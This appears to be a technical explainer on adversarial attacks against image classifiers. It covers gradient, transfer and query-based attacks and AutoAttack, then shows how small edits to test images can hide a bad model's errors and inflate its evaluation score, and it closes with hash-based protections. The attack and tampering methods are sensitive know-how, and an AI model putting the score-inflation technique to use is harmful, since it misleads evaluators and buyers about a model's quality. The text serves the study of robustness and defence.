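For example, a linear classifier might have three input values, weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −0.5, and answer "frog" when its score is positive and "truck" otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), whose true label is "frog", scores 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the classifier is right. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers the two values with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. Changing each value by ε = 0.1 gives the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which lowers the score to −0.15 and changes the answer to "truck".

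The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so the score fell by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. No other change within the budget could lower it further, which makes the sign method exact for a linear classifier. But the change is larger than needed to reach the boundary, which the distance formula puts at 0.2 / 3.5 ≈ 0.057 per value.

A single large step uses only the gradient at x, although a neural network's gradient varies from point to point. This step is still often enough to fool an undefended network. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 images and got an error rate of 87.15%, with the network giving the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also describes a variant for an ℓ2 budget, in which the attacker follows the gradient itself instead of its signs.

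PGD replaces the single step with many small ones. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π returns the result to the nearest allowed point. Under an ℓ∞ budget, Π is just clipping: any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and so does any value outside the range from 0 to 1. The attacker can repeat the whole run from several random starts and keep the most damaging result.

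Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested the sign method and PGD on a small digit-classification network with 98.63% clean accuracy. At ε = 0.05, accuracy was similar under both attacks, at 95.03% with the sign method and 93.90% with PGD. At ε = 0.15, it was 60.20% with the sign method and 32.47% with PGD. By ε = 0.3, it was below 2% under both.

How well PGD works depends on its settings. Hummel and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.2, so at ε = 0.3 a black pixel that started at 0 could never reach 0.3. The attack still succeeded against their network, but the same settings might miss adversarial examples for a more robust one.

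Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers, so the team conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence mostly compares PGD with itself, since every run maximised the same loss by the same rule. Still, the conjecture held up fairly well on their CIFAR-10 model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked that model with a different loss and a better step rule, among other things, and lowered its robust accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

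### Searching for the smallest change

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the distance formula for a linear classifier and apply it repeatedly. With two classes, the attacker computes the score f(x) and its gradient, pretends that the boundary is flat, and jumps to where it would then be:

r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

If the label hasn't changed, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new point and jumps again. Finally, the attacker lengthens the total change by 2% so that the input crosses the boundary instead of landing on it.

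One jump is enough for the three-value frog. The ℓ2 version changes the input by (−0.076, 0.038, −0.019), a length of 0.087, mostly in the value with the largest weight. The ℓ∞ version changes every value by 0.057, or 0.058 after the extra 2%.

With more classes, the attacker makes the same estimate for each rival class and moves towards the nearest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. The method is greedy, so it may miss a closer boundary, but the changes it finds are small. On one CIFAR-10 network, the changes averaged 2.3% of the length of the image, compared with 12% for the sign method. The slower optimisation used by Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4%, but took over 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

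The comparison with the sign method is a bit unfair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for all images, large enough for the method to fool the network on 90% of them, and measured the size of the changes in the ℓ2 norm, although the method is designed for ℓ∞. In the ℓ∞ norm, the sign method's changes were three times as large as DeepFool's, rather than five times.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, takes much more computation. They turn the requirement of an error into a penalty, so that ordinary gradient descent can handle it:

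minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Here t is the wrong class the attacker is aiming for, and Zᵢ is the network's score for class i before it converts the scores to probabilities. With κ = 0, the penalty is positive while any other class scores higher than t, and it reaches zero when t's score equals the highest of the others. A larger κ keeps the search going until t's score exceeds every other score by κ. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to attack a second network that the search had not used.

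The constant c balances the two goals. If c is too small, the search barely alters the image and finds no error, and if it is too large, the search finds an error but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that produces an error. When they compared designs, they tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep pixel values in range, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w. They then round the result to the 256 levels an image file can store, because changes this small may be lost in rounding.

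"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven penalties for pushing an image toward a target class t, and the worst gave changes about three times as large as the best. The worst was based on cross-entropy, the log-probability loss that earlier attackers had used most. The probability of t hardly responds to a small change near the original image but responds very strongly near the decision boundary, so no single value of c, the weight on the penalty, suits the whole path. The network's raw scores, by contrast, change almost linearly. In an extreme case, the final attack made an ImageNet network give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, one level out of 255.

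Minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner give an upper bound on each image's distance to the boundary. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD only shows whether it found an error within ε, so it needs a separate run for each budget. Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds errors at distances of 2, 5, 9 and 20 levels from four images. From that one run, the estimated robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4 levels and 50% at 8. When only one value of ε matters, PGD takes less computation, because a minimum-norm attack keeps shortening changes that are already within the budget.

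### Attacking without the weights

An attacker who can't see the target model's gradient can use a substitute model's gradient instead. In this method, called a transfer attack, the attacker trains the substitute on similar data, makes adversarial examples against it, and submits them to the target. The search uses no queries to the target, but the result depends on how good the substitute is.

Mądry and colleagues compared direct and transfer attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy. Seven PGD steps using the network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Examples made against a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and examples made against a network with the same design but ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%. High accuracy under a transfer attack may therefore just mean that the substitute network was a poor match for the target.

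Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, cite work in which examples made against several substitute models at once fooled the target model up to 100% of the time in some settings. They also describe how an attacker who lacks training data can generate artificial inputs, label them using the target model, and train a substitute on those labels. This method had worked on simple data such as handwritten digits, but nobody had yet shown that it worked on photographs.

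If the target returns probabilities or scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them. The simplest way is to nudge one input value up and down by a small h and compare the losses:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ (J(x + heᵢ) − J(x − heᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 elsewhere. That takes two queries per value. A single gradient would cost 6,144 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 on an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values.

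*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradient. The attacker picks a square at a random position in the image, shifts the colours inside it as far as the budget allows, keeps the change if the loss goes up, and then tries another square. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes that the squares shrink on a fixed schedule and that the attack always uses the full budget. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier ℓ∞ attack of this kind.

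Some systems return only a label. For these, Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack, which begins with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
2. If the model still gets the new image wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if the model still gets it wrong, and otherwise go back.
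4. Adjust the step sizes and repeat.

The adjustment uses the fact that, next to a nearly flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long. The image gradually slides along the boundary until it can't get any closer to the original.

On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, the median squared size of the changes was about a third larger than DeepFool's and less than half that of the Carlini–Wagner attack. That result is impressive for an attacker who sees only labels, but the search took about 1.2 million predictions per image. An attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible change can stop much earlier. In one targeted run that started from a picture of a Dalmatian, the image looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries, with no visible trace of the dog, but the model still classified it as a Dalmatian. *ADBA* (2024) saves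 queries by comparing two directions at the same approximate distance. If only one of them changes the label, that direction is better, so the attacker doesn't have to locate the boundary exactly.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. They found these harder to attack than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered images had slightly noticeable noise.

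The costs below for DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and the Boundary Attack are the averages that Brendel and colleagues measured on 20 images with ResNet-50.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Sign method | Gradients | 1 gradient |
| PGD | Gradients | 1 gradient per step, often 20 to 100 steps |
| DeepFool | Gradients | about 7 predictions and 37 gradients |
| Carlini–Wagner | Gradients | about 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradients |
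| Transfer | A substitute model, usually trained on similar data | no queries during the search |
| Square Attack | Scores | thousands of queries |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | about 1.2 million queries to converge |

### Universal changes, patches and objects

The attacks so far compute a new δ for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools the model on many images. For a linear classifier this takes no extra work, because the sign method's answer doesn't depend on the input. Adding (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) lowers the score of every frog by 0.35, so the classifier gets every frog wrong whose score was below 0.35. A network's gradient differs between images, so the attacker has to maximise the average loss over a collection of them:

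maximise the average of J(θ, x + δ, y) over images x, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An adversarial patch covers only a small region of an image, but the attacker may use any colours inside it. The attacker averages the loss over many images and positions so that the patch works wherever it is placed. For a physical object, the attacker must also average over distance, angle and lighting, and use only printable colours. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work in which altered images still fooled a network after being photographed.

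Physical attacks are usually easy to see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that the best-known altered stop signs are conspicuous. They also discuss a pair of glasses that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Anyone nearby can see the glasses, but a guard may have no reason to suspect them.

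### Text, audio and malware

In text, the gradient can point to a change that doesn't correspond to any word. An attacker can use it to rank possible swaps of letters or words, but then has to choose one and check that the message still means the same thing. The model also splits text into pieces before processing it, so a one-letter typo can change several of its inputs.

Hummel and colleagues tested a spam filter with 98.75% accuracy by replacing letters with digits, inserting spaces and adding a polite closing phrase to spam messages. None of the messages they tested got through as legitimate. They chose the edits in advance and didn't search for ones that would fool this filter, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined spammer.

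Gilmer and colleagues describe two ways to make adversarial audio. Some researchers made sounds that a voice assistant recognizes as a command but people can't understand. Others altered a clean recording enough to change its transcript while keeping it 99% similar to the original. A short burst of unintelligible noise might attract more attention than the altered recording, depending on where people hear it.

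A malware author has to keep the program working but doesn't care how different it looks. Some viruses already encrypt their contents and generate a new decryption routine for each copy. Gilmer and colleagues therefore find it implausible to assume that malware authors take a random malicious file and change only a few of the features the detector uses. A limit on how many features can change may also be too loose, since some combinations of features may not correspond to any program that runs.

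### An attack with nothing to tune

An evaluator who runs PGD has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a bad choice makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it:

- **APGD with cross-entropy loss** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, run once for 100 steps.
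- **Targeted APGD with the DLR loss** runs the same search against nine wrong classes, with 100 steps for each.
- **Targeted FAB** is a minimum-norm attack that treats the boundary with one rival class as flat, somewhat like DeepFool. It also runs 100 steps against each of nine classes.
- **Square Attack** uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The targeted attacks cover all nine wrong classes for each CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, they cover the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

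APGD starts with a step of 2ε, which lets it explore the whole allowed region. It reviews the step size at set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the previous checkpoint and the step wasn't cut there. After each cut it restarts from the best point so far. It also adds some momentum, so each step partly continues the previous one.

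The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a network's score for the correct class is 5 higher than for its only serious rival. The rival's probability is then about 0.7%, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change any prediction, but the gap becomes 500, and the rival's probability is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient vanishes, and PGD has nothing to follow. DLR divides one gap by another:

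DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays the same. AutoAttack uses a slightly different form that aims at one class at a time.

Croce and Hein kept every AutoAttack setting the same across data sets, models and norms. On 49 published models without randomness, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. This is good evidence that the fixed settings work on models of that period, but it can't show that they will work on defences designed with AutoAttack in mind. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test.

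Using four attacks helps most when one of them fails badly. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while targeted APGD with DLR left 0%. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50% because different attacks succeeded on different images. The extra attacks made little difference on the model of Mądry and colleagues, where the best single attack left 44.28% accuracy and all four together left 44.04%.

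### Do small perturbations match any real attacker?

Gilmer and colleagues object to the rules that nearly all these attacks follow. Well over fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may only make changes with a small norm. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

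Attackers don't always need to keep their changes to an input small. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can try to evade a copyright detector by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because the viewers won't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. The ℓp norm of a change is also a poor measure of how noticeable it is. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is barely visible, but the ℓp distance between the original and the shifted image is usually large.

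A simple alternative to altering images is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered images make this easier. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 95.2% on these images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, so the expected number of random images needed to find an error falls from about 21 to about eight.

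Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, which nobody had broken within that limit. When they altered only background pixels, leaving the digit readable, accuracy fell to 0%. They also fooled the network by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six tries and no knowledge of the network's weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) wouldn't count either result as breaking the defence, because the changes fall outside the threat model for which robustness was claimed. That seems fair to the defence, but the claim is then of little use to anyone whose attackers can make larger changes.

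Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, disagrees with part of it. He argues that security depends less on how many inputs a model gets wrong than on how easily an attacker can find and reuse one. The sign method's outputs take up no volume in image space, yet they fool most undefended networks. He suggests weighting accuracy by how often attackers are likely to appear. If a share q of inputs comes from an attacker, expected accuracy is (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy has higher expected accuracy than one with 87% clean and 46% robust accuracy until q reaches 8/54, or about 15%.

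*RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard of the same name, describes robustness to small ℓp changes as "necessary but not sufficient". *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) similarly calls it the foundation for robustness to other changes, and adds that nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing.

Robustness to small pixel changes is necessary for robustness to a broader attack when the attacker's options include those small changes. Someone who may alter an image in any way that preserves its content may also alter it by 8/255, so a model that fails against that change fails against this attacker. The same doesn't follow for someone who puts stickers on a stop sign, because they can't control individual pixels in the camera's picture. Progress on small changes also may not carry over to larger ones. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped in 2014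 that it would, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best ℓp defences had not generalised to other threat models.

Tampering with test data fits the small-norm rules better than most security examples do. The tamperer must work with images someone else chose, can edit each pixel directly, and has a reason to hide the changes, because a developer may compare the images with their labels. If nobody checks, larger changes would work just as well.

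## How can altered test inputs change the verdict on a model?

Suppose a company accepts only image classifiers that score at least 90% on the CIFAR-10 test set. An ordinary network that classifies 9,438 of the 10,000 images correctly should pass, and an adversarially trained network that classifies 8,408 correctly should fail. But someone could alter a separate copy of the test set for each network, causing 439 new errors in the first and correcting 592 errors in the second. The scores would then be 89.99% and exactly 90%, so the company would get both decisions wrong, although no more than 6% of the images in either copy had changed.

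*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows how far an attacker can move a model's test score by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. An ordinary network's accuracy could be set anywhere from 0% to 100%, and an adversarially trained network's anywhere from 52% to 97%. The paper introduced the term "hypocritical example" for an input altered so that a model classifies it correctly when it would otherwise have made a mistake. Earlier work on attacks had mostly tried to make accurate models fail. Raising a bad model's score may be more dangerous, because people tend to investigate a disappointing result and accept a good one.

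### Turning an error into a correct answer

For an image x that the model gets wrong, a hypocritical example is an altered image x + δ for which

f(x + δ) = y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

To find one, the attacker lowers the loss on the true label instead of raising it. With PGD, this only means replacing a plus sign with a minus sign:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))).

On the three-value classifier from earlier, this reverses the attack on the frog. Moving each value of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) by 0.1 in the helpful direction raises the score from −0.15 to 0.2, which changes the answer from "truck" back to "frog".

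This is a targeted attack whose target is the true label, so it can work even on a model that has learned nothing about frogs. It only requires that the model label some image within 8 levels of the original as "frog", and ordinary networks do this for almost any original. Once the model is in use, nobody alters its inputs to help it, so it makes its usual errors.

### How bad can a model be and still pass?

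Tao and colleagues made bad models on purpose by training networks on four versions of a data set:

- **Noise:** they replaced every image with random pixels and kept the labels.
- **Mislabelling:** they kept the images and replaced the labels with random ones, so about 90% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong.
- **Poisoning:** they altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a particular wrong class, and kept the correct label. A network trained on these images learns to associate the alterations with the wrong classes.
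- **Quality:** they left the images and labels alone.

They also tested a network with random weights and no training. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and 20 PGD steps, the results for the network design ResNet-18 were:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after hypocritical changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 82.6% |
| Noise | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| Mislabelling | 9.8% | 100.0% |
| Poisoning | 11.1% | 100.0% |
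| Quality | 94.4% | 100.0% |

Guessing would score 10%. If the pass mark were 99.9%, all five networks would fail on the unaltered images, but three would pass on the altered ones. An evaluator couldn't tell the network trained on random labels from the one trained on good data.

The results were similar for three other network designs and three other data sets, including Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the accuracy of the network trained on random labels rose from 0.48% to 99.99%. Results varied more for untrained networks. A small one without convolutions rose from 8.56% to 99.56% on CIFAR-10, but a much deeper one reached only 40.64%. An untrained ResNet-18 reached 4.50% on Tiny-ImageNet. Tao and colleagues suggest that the weights of untrained networks may be badly scaled. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack was weaker on some of the trained networks too. The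 small network trained on good data rose from 58.09% to 88.74%, compared with 99.31% under the ℓ∞ budget.

An attacker who can write to both the training set and the test set can ruin a model and hide the damage. Critics of attacks that ruin a model by corrupting its training data had pointed out that the developer would notice the poor test score. They are right as long as the test set is clean, since the poisoned ResNet-18 gets 11.1% on a clean one.

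### What share of the errors can an attacker hide?

Tao and colleagues use three quantities to break down three kinds of risk: a model's error rate on unaltered images (e), the share of its correct answers that an attacker can turn into errors by altering the images (a), and the share of its errors that an attacker can turn into correct answers in the same way (h).

Adversarial risk is the share of images for which some allowed change, including no change, leads to a wrong answer. Every image that the model already gets wrong counts, and so does a share a of the others:

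adversarial risk = e + (1 − e)a.

This is 1 minus robust accuracy. Hypocritical risk is the share of images for which some allowed change leads to the right answer. All the correctly classified images count, plus a share h of the errors:

hypocritical risk = (1 − e) + eh = 1 − e(1 − h).

This number is high for any accurate model, even one whose errors nobody can hide, so h is the better measure of the danger. Stability risk is the share of images for which some allowed change alters the predicted class at all. For a correctly classified image, any change of class is an error, which gives the same a as before. For the errors, let s be the share that an attacker can move to any other class, right or wrong:

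stability risk = (1 − e)a + es, with s ≥ h.

The inequality holds because moving an error to the correct class is one way of changing its class.

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 84.08% clean accuracy, so e is 15.92%. Hypocritical changes raised its accuracy to 96.92%, which cut the error rate to 3.08%. This hid 12.84 of the 15.92 points of error, so h is about 81%. Adversarial changes lowered its accuracy to 51.98%, a drop of 32.10 points from the clean accuracy, so a is 32.10 / 84.08, or about 38%. The adversarial risk is then 15.92 + 32.10 = 48.02%, which matches the 51.98% accuracy under attack.

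The formula for adversarial risk doesn't include h, the share of a model's errors that an attacker can hide. Two models with the same e and a therefore have the same adversarial risk, even if an attacker can hide every error of one and none of the other's. This means that training a model on adversarial examples doesn't directly make its errors harder to hide. It does lower h indirectly, from 100% for the ordinary network, probably because it makes a network less sensitive to small changes in general.

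A developer who wanted to lower h directly would have to train the network to keep giving a wrong answer across the whole neighbourhood of an image it misclassifies. Adversarial training instead trains the network to give the correct answer across the whole neighbourhood. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output, comes closer to lowering h directly because it is designed to reduce stability risk, which includes s, and h can't be larger than s.

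The 81% figure is a lower bound, because a better attack might hide more errors. Tampering with the Carlini–Wagner loss raised accuracy to 97.29%, which means it hid 83% of the errors. A single gradient step raised accuracy to only 88.96%, hiding 31% of them. Someone who tried only that weaker attack would wrongly conclude that tampering cannot hide most errors.

### When only part of the test set is altered

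If a tamperer picks a share q of the test images at random and hides whatever errors they can among them, the expected score is

(1 − e) + qeh.

With q = 30%, the adversarially trained network's score rises to 84.08 + 0.3 × 12.84 = 87.9%, an increase of more than ten standard errors.

A tamperer who can run the model can select which images to alter instead of choosing at random. Altering only the 1,284 errors that the attack can hide gives the full 96.92% and changes less than 13% of the files. The ordinary network reaches 100% with 562 altered images, while the network trained on random labels needs about 9,020. Tampering therefore takes the fewest edits when a model is already close to the pass mark, where a small change in the score is also most likely to affect the decision.

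### Can training make errors harder to hide?

Tao and colleagues tested adversarial training, TRADES and a method of their own called THRM. THRM makes a hypocritical version of each training image and penalises the network if its output differs between the original and that version. In both TRADES and THRM, a number λ sets the weight of the penalty. They also tried ℓ∞-dist nets, whose design limits how far the class scores can move when the input changes. The CIFAR-10 results, with the last two columns worked out from their accuracies, were:

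| Network | Clean accuracy | After hypocritical changes | Errors hidden | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 100.00% | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adversarial training | 84.08% | 96.92% | 81% | 12.8 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 81.05% | 95.17% | 75% | 14.1 |
| THRM, λ = 40 | 81.19% | 94.18% | 69% | 13.0 |
| THRM, λ = 100 | 73.65% | 85.85% | 46% | 12.2 |
| TRADES, λ = 100 | 65.82% | 79.30% | 39% | 13.5 |
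| ℓ∞-dist net | 56.66% | 77.06% | 47% | 20.4 |

Tao and colleagues judge the defences mainly by the share of errors hidden, and all of the defences reduce that share. But the number of points gained determines how far a buyer who trusts the altered score is misled. Every defended network in the table gains more than twice as many points as the undefended one, because the defences also cause many more errors.

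THRM does better on the data sets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gain fell from 23.2 points with ordinary training to 11.4 with THRM at λ = 100, and on Tiny-ImageNet it fell from 35.7 to 12.4. THRM still lowered clean accuracy substantially, by 14 points on CIFAR-100 and 16 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Their toy problem suggests that some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. It divides a line into strips of width ε. In every other strip all the examples are positive, and in the rest only a quarter are. The most accurate classifier answers "positive" in the all-positive strips and "negative" in the others, and is wrong on 1/8 of the examples. Each error is a positive example in a mostly negative strip, so an attacker can hide it by shifting the example at most ε into a strip where the classifier answers "positive". A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong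 on 3/8 of the examples, but an attacker can't hide any of its errors because its answer never changes.

The ℓ∞-dist net guarantees that if no pixel value changes by more than ε, none of its class scores can change by more than ε. The top score can therefore fall by at most ε and the true class's score can rise by at most ε, so an attacker can't hide an error if the gap between the two scores is more than 2ε. By this rule, an attacker could hide at most 63% of the network's errors, leaving at least 37% visible. Tao and colleagues describe that 37% as "nearly half", which overstates it.

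In adversarially trained networks, misclassified inputs were also much easier to push into the correct class than into an arbitrary one, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This is probably because the correct class often ranks second when a reasonably good network is wrong.

Only the developer can use these defences, because they all change how the network is trained. They may protect an honest developer against a third party who tampers with the test data, but a buyer can't apply them to a finished model, and a developer who wants to hide errors won't use them. The experiments with these defences also left out the noise and mislabelling data, partly because adversarial training has trouble fitting such data, so no defence has been tested on the worst models in the study.

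### Can the evaluator attack the altered images?

An evaluator could respond by attacking the test images and reporting robust accuracy instead. In principle, this exposes every error that the tampering hid. If the tamperer moved an image by δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, an evaluator with the same limit can move it by −δ, which restores the original image and the error. Tampering therefore can't raise true robust accuracy above the model's clean accuracy on the original images, so the network trained on random labels could score at most about 10%.

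The tamperer can still help with images that the model classifies correctly but not robustly. Tao and colleagues left open how much this could raise a score, and Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) measured it in *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-Faced Attacks*. Their tamperer looks for a change δ after which no further change t within the budget causes an error. The search alternates between attacking the current image to find the most damaging t and adjusting δ to lower the loss with that t in place.

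"Two-faced" changes to the test images raised the measured robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 51.72% to 82.81%. Plain hypocritical changes raised it to 78.58%. One published model from the RobustBench leaderboard went from 62.60% to 89.14%. The increase was similar when the evaluator used other attacks on the same altered images. Measured robust accuracy rose from 51.00% to 81.47% under APGD, from 48.60% to 77.39% under FAB, and from 55.02% to 82.68% under Square Attack.

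The trick worked poorly on an ordinary ResNet-18, which rose from 0.08% to only 17.38% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Testing robust accuracy would therefore stop a tamperer from passing off an ordinary network, but it would also reject a good ordinary network. The test is a useful safeguard only if the buyer needs a robust model anyway.

Zhou and colleagues also report that more robust models are more vulnerable to two-faced changes. This follows partly from their definition of "two-faced risk", which equals robust accuracy plus the share of non-robust correct answers that the tamperer can protect, so it rises with robust accuracy even if the attack gets no better. But in one of their own comparisons, on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more often against a network trained with standard adversarial training than against a more robust one trained with TRADES.

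### Who could carry this out?

In all of Tao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could edit every test image and had the finished model's weights. The person most likely to have both kinds of access is a developer who also supplies or hosts the test data. A developer who can read the test images in advance could simply train on them, so altering them makes more sense when the model is already fixed. Anyone with write access could instead change the recorded labels to match the model's answers, but an inspector would notice a frog labelled "truck" and would miss small pixel changes.

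Tao and colleagues suggest two attackers with less access. One posts altered images online and waits for someone to collect them for a test set. This seems hard to carry out at scale. The attacker doesn't know which images the collector will choose, will probably control only a few of them, and may be acting before the model exists. Resizing or compressing the images might also destroy the changes.

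Their other attacker poses as a road cleaner and alters a stop sign on a route where self-driving cars take an official test. Pixel-level changes wouldn't survive being photographed from a moving car, but larger ones could. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed stickers and surface patterns that make objects easier for a network to recognise. To make a sticker for tigers, for example, they pasted it at random positions and angles on training images of tigers and repeatedly adjusted its colours to lower the network's loss. Stickers covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points on ImageNet photographs with fog, blur and other corruptions.

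Salman and colleagues meant their stickers to be useful, for instance to someone who controls both a drone and its landing pad. But test results become misleading if the stickers are on the test objects and not on the objects the system will meet later. Each class had its own sticker, so a network could score well by recognising the sticker and ignoring the object. The stickers are easy to see, though, and an inspector who visits the test site could remove them.

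An attacker who doesn't have the model can make the changes using a substitute and hope that they also work on the real model. Tao and colleagues also left open whether they do, but Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence from two-faced images. The measured robust accuracy of their ResNet-18 was 51.72% on unaltered images and 84.79% on images altered for that network. On images altered for two other large networks, it was 73.55% and 71.62%, or about 60% to 66% of the full gain. On images altered for a small network without convolutions, it was only 58.18%.

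All those networks had gone through the same kind of adversarial training on the same data, which probably helped. Results for ordinary targeted attacks are more mixed. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) points out that such attacks are strictly harder than attacks that accept any error. Their transfer rates also depend heavily on the method. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), when attackers used one network design, DenseNet-121, as a substitute for another, VGG-16, a basic attack hit the chosen class 11.3% of the time and an improved one 50.3%.

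The success rate also depends on the target class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested a single substitute against seven network designs on CIFAR-100 and reported average success rates of 93.6% for "bicycle" and 40.5% for "road". Success rates from different papers may not be comparable, because common practices lead to unfair comparisons, as Wang, Ge and colleagues warn in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of hundreds of papers on transfer.

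Hypocritical changes may transfer better than these figures suggest, since the image already shows the target class and the correct class is often the model's second choice. This reasoning fails for a network trained on random labels, because there is no particular reason to expect it to share patterns with any substitute model. An attacker without access to the model could probably raise a mediocre model's score by transfer, but there is little reason to expect a jump from 10% to 100%.

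### Protecting the test data

A tamperer has to change the test data, so an evaluator can protect any model's score by protecting the files. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing one pixel's value by one produces a completely different digest, and for a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest.

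The collector computes a digest for every image and for the list of labels as soon as the test set is complete, and publishes the digests somewhere that the people storing the data can't edit. Just before the test, the evaluator computes the digests again and compares them with the published ones. A tamperer can still defeat the check by replacing both the files and the published digests, or by changing the software that loads and resizes the images once they have been checked, so that software needs a digest too.

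If the evaluator publishes digests of the test images before seeing the model, nobody can later tailor the images to that model unnoticed. If the developer also submits a digest of the model's weights before seeing the images, they can't later tune the model to those images unnoticed either. An attacker who wants to alter the images in advance then has to rely on transfer.

Hashes only show that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed its digest. If an image was altered before it reached the collector, its digest will still match at every later check. With the older MD5 function, a dishonest supplier could also prepare two different files with the same digest, get one approved, and later swap in the other.

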